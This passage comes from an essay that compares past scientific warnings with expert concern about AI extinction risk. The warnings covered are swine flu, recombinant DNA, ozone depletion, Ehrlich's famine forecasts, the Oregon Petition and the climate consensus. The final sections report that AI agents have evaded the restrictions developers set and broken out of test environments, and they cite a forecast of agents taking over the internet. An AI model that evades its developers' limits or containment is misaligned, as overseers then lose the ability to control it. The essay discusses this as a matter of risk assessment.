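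One of the four false alarms is especially relevant to AI because the experts were unanimous. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one of them died. The virus was similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Many flu specialists thought that a major epidemic was due because they came every 11 years, and that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. President Ford called a meeting of the country's leading experts, who all voted to vaccinate the entire population. But some of them felt that he had already decided, and an earlier committee had barely discussed one member's suggestion to stockpile the vaccine and wait.

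About 40 million Americans got the swine flu vaccine in 1976 before officials stopped the program over a link to a rare nerve disease. The predicted epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what was at stake, and they may be right. But the experts' unanimous vote was little stronger as evidence than one well-informed opinion, because they had all relied on the same few theories.

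### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists put genes for antibiotic resistance into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, where they worked. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this led scientists at a conference that summer to ask the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to address the risks. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared that harmless microbes might become resistant to drugs, make toxins or cause cancer. Researchers around the world observed the halt, which delayed their own work, so they gave up more than they would have by signing a statement.

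In February 1975, 155 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow the halt in recombinant DNA experiments. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled that there were few data and that nobody knew whether the altered cells posed any risk. Some scientists were certain that the research risked disaster. Others, including James Watson, who had helped call for the halt, opposed restrictions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, recorded that participants disagreed about how to assess the risks but almost all accepted that every experiment needed adequate containment.

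Twenty years and millions of experiments later, nobody had documented any hazard to public health. Berg and Singer wrote that the people who had seen no risk were right, and their judgment is credible because they had helped organize the meeting. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature. But the organizers had never claimed that disaster was likely. They had asked for time to study the risks and for rules that could change, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and some were taught in good high schools.

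### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had much more to go on when they published their warning in June 1974, although nobody had observed any damage. They were studying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, the gases would survive for 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland calculated that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine atoms, which would then destroy ozone in two steps:

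Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy more ozone, the gas that shields living things from most ultraviolet light. Two other scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had worked out the chlorine reactions separately.

Annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning. Manufacturers said that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was unproven and that governments should wait until someone had measured a loss. But other scientists could test parts of the theory without waiting for the damage. In 1975, measurements from balloons showed that CFCs became scarcer with height in the stratosphere, as calculated, and a year later instruments detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) there.

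The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported huge seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland (1996) said that atmospheric levels of some CFCs had already peaked, but that large Antarctic losses would continue until the middle of the 21st century.

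Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but for years nobody could say how large it was. Official American estimates of the eventual worldwide ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, the year before the British report. The hole over Antarctica surprised nearly everyone because it depends on reactions on the surface of cloud particles. The 1974 calculations covered only reactions between gases, and Molina and Rowland said then that almost nothing was known about the effect of particles. Their case shows that scientists can have excellent reasons to believe in a danger even when estimates of its size are very unreliable.

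### Paul Ehrlich's famines

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich also had a mechanism, and alarming facts to support it. In 1968 the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, close to the fastest rate ever, and India had recently needed huge shipments of American grain to get through two droughts. Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold more than 2 million copies, and he appeared on The Tonight Show more than 20 times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. He later forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans, as Retro Report recounts.

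Plant breeders were already proving Ehrlich wrong. New high-yield varieties helped India harvest a record wheat crop in 1968. Ehrlich's best-known critic, the economist Julian Simon, argued that people respond to shortages by producing more and finding substitutes. In 1980 Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years. Simon won, although he would have lost the same bet in many other decades.

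Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions predicted, and the world's death rate fell. Later editions of the book moved the predicted famines to the 1980s, according to the Cambridge Blog (2017). Famine killed 1.1 million people in the 2010s, according to a hostile obituary from the Genetic Literacy Project, *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). The world's population was by then about twice as large as in 1968.

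Ehrlich wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his defenders can't argue that his warning prevented the disaster. He was an expert on butterflies and ecology, but his forecast depended on farming, trade and how many children people would choose to have. Like Hinton in his forecast about radiologists, Ehrlich was wrong mainly about how people would respond.

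### The Oregon Petition

The Oregon Petition, which offered reassurance rather than a warning, shows that a weak position can attract many signatures. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private group, began circulating it in 1998. The petition urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and stated that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming. It eventually had 31,487 signatures, about 90 times as many as the CAIS statement had when it was released.

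A former president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote the covering letter, and the mailing included a manuscript formatted almost exactly like an article in the Academy's journal. The Academy's *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) denied any connection with the petition and pointed out that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript. The Academy's own study had concluded that warming was enough of a threat to justify prompt action. Rowland and Cicerone, who had both warned about ozone depletion, were on the council that issued the statement.

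Anyone with a bachelor's degree in one of the listed fields could sign the OISM petition, according to Skeptical Science. Like other such lists, it didn't give the number of people who could have signed. Gigafact's *Do the 31,000 signatures of the OISM Petition Project invalidate the scientific consensus* (2025) calculates that the signatories were about 0.25% of American science graduates, and that only 0.1% of the signatories were climatologists. According to Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?*, Scientific American sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields and could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of those was an active climate researcher.

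The world has warmed by more than half a degree Celsius since 1998. The CAIS list is much better evidence than the petition because of who signed it, not how many people did.

### What climate scientists agree about

Expert concern about AI can be compared with the consensus on climate change. Scientific American reported a study in which only 2.5% of the 200 most-published climate researchers were unconvinced that people are warming the planet. A 2021 review of 88,125 climate papers found agreement above 99%, according to Skeptical Science.

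The main reason to believe climate scientists is the evidence behind those percentages, which includes temperature records that even a skeptic can check and models that have passed tests. In 1967, for example, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, and instruments later recorded both changes. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, NASA scientists used a climate model to forecast a temporary global cooling of about half a degree, which is roughly what happened.

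Agreement among AI researchers mostly reflects their judgment. The 5% median in ESPAI is not based on measurements or a tested model. Researchers could reach a consensus on how often AI agents break out of test environments, much like the consensus on climate, but they cannot yet reach one on whether a loss of control would lead to extinction.

The climate consensus is also about a more modest claim, that human activity is warming the planet. Few climate scientists believe that warming will kill everyone. The equivalent claim about AI would be that AI agents sometimes get around the limits their developers set, and there is now good evidence that they do.

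Climate scientists made a useful forecast before warming was obvious. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, and that range has held up well. The panel could rely on well-tested physics of how gases absorb heat, but forecasts of extinction from AI have no such theory behind them.

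### Why these cases give no base rate

Scientists' warnings were right about ozone, wrong about famine and swine flu, and mostly wrong about recombinant DNA. These four cases can't be used to estimate how often such warnings come true, because nobody picked them at random. People remember warnings that came true or failed spectacularly, and forget the rest.

Suppose scientists have issued 200 warnings and 20 were correct. If people remember 18 of the correct warnings and 18 of the 180 mistaken ones, half of the warnings they remember will be correct, although only 10% of all the warnings were. If people remember embarrassing failures better than successes, they will underestimate how often warnings were correct. The European Environment Agency's 14 cases are an extreme example of selection, because the editors looked for warnings that governments should have heeded.

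A warning that people act on can look false afterwards. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, there would have been no ozone hole over Antarctica, and people might now think the ban was unnecessary. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software before the year 2000, and then very little went wrong, so people still argue about whether the Y2K warnings were justified.

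Evidence sometimes shows whether precautions prevented a predicted harm or the warning was mistaken. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the winter of 1976, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the American vaccinations can't have stopped it. Regulators gradually relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA, and no harm followed.

The historical record is no help in judging warnings of human extinction. Every past warning has failed, as people often point out, but nobody would be around to notice if one had come true. The record would also be the same if humanity had survived several great dangers by luck.

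### What the better warnings had in common

The cases suggest why some warnings were better founded than others, although one can always find a pattern in a few examples after the fact. A stated mechanism helps but is not enough, since Ehrlich and the scientists at Asilomar had one too. The ozone warning differed because chemists could test the steps of its mechanism separately, in the laboratory and then in the stratosphere. The swine flu forecast relied partly on supposed cycles of 11 and 60 years, and nobody had a good explanation for why flu should follow them.

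Near-term predictions matter because they show how forecasters respond to the results. Molina and Rowland's theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer passed its first tests within two years. The biologists who called for limits on recombinant DNA research at Asilomar accepted weaker rules as their fears proved groundless. Paul Ehrlich predicted a later date for mass famines when they did not occur as he had forecast.

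Forecasts also did better when they depended less on human choices. The reactions that destroy ozone would be the same whatever governments decided, while the famines Ehrlich predicted depended on the choices of millions of farmers and parents.

Warnings about AI have some of these strengths. Researchers have described how developers might lose control of an AI system, and agents have since evaded restrictions in ways that many people had dismissed as science fiction. The later steps are harder to test safely, and they depend on how companies and governments respond, which is the kind of thing Ehrlich misjudged. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is easier to check, because the period ends in September 2027. If nothing like that has become possible by then, that should count against his judgment, unless companies prevented it by improving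 their containment in response to the warning.
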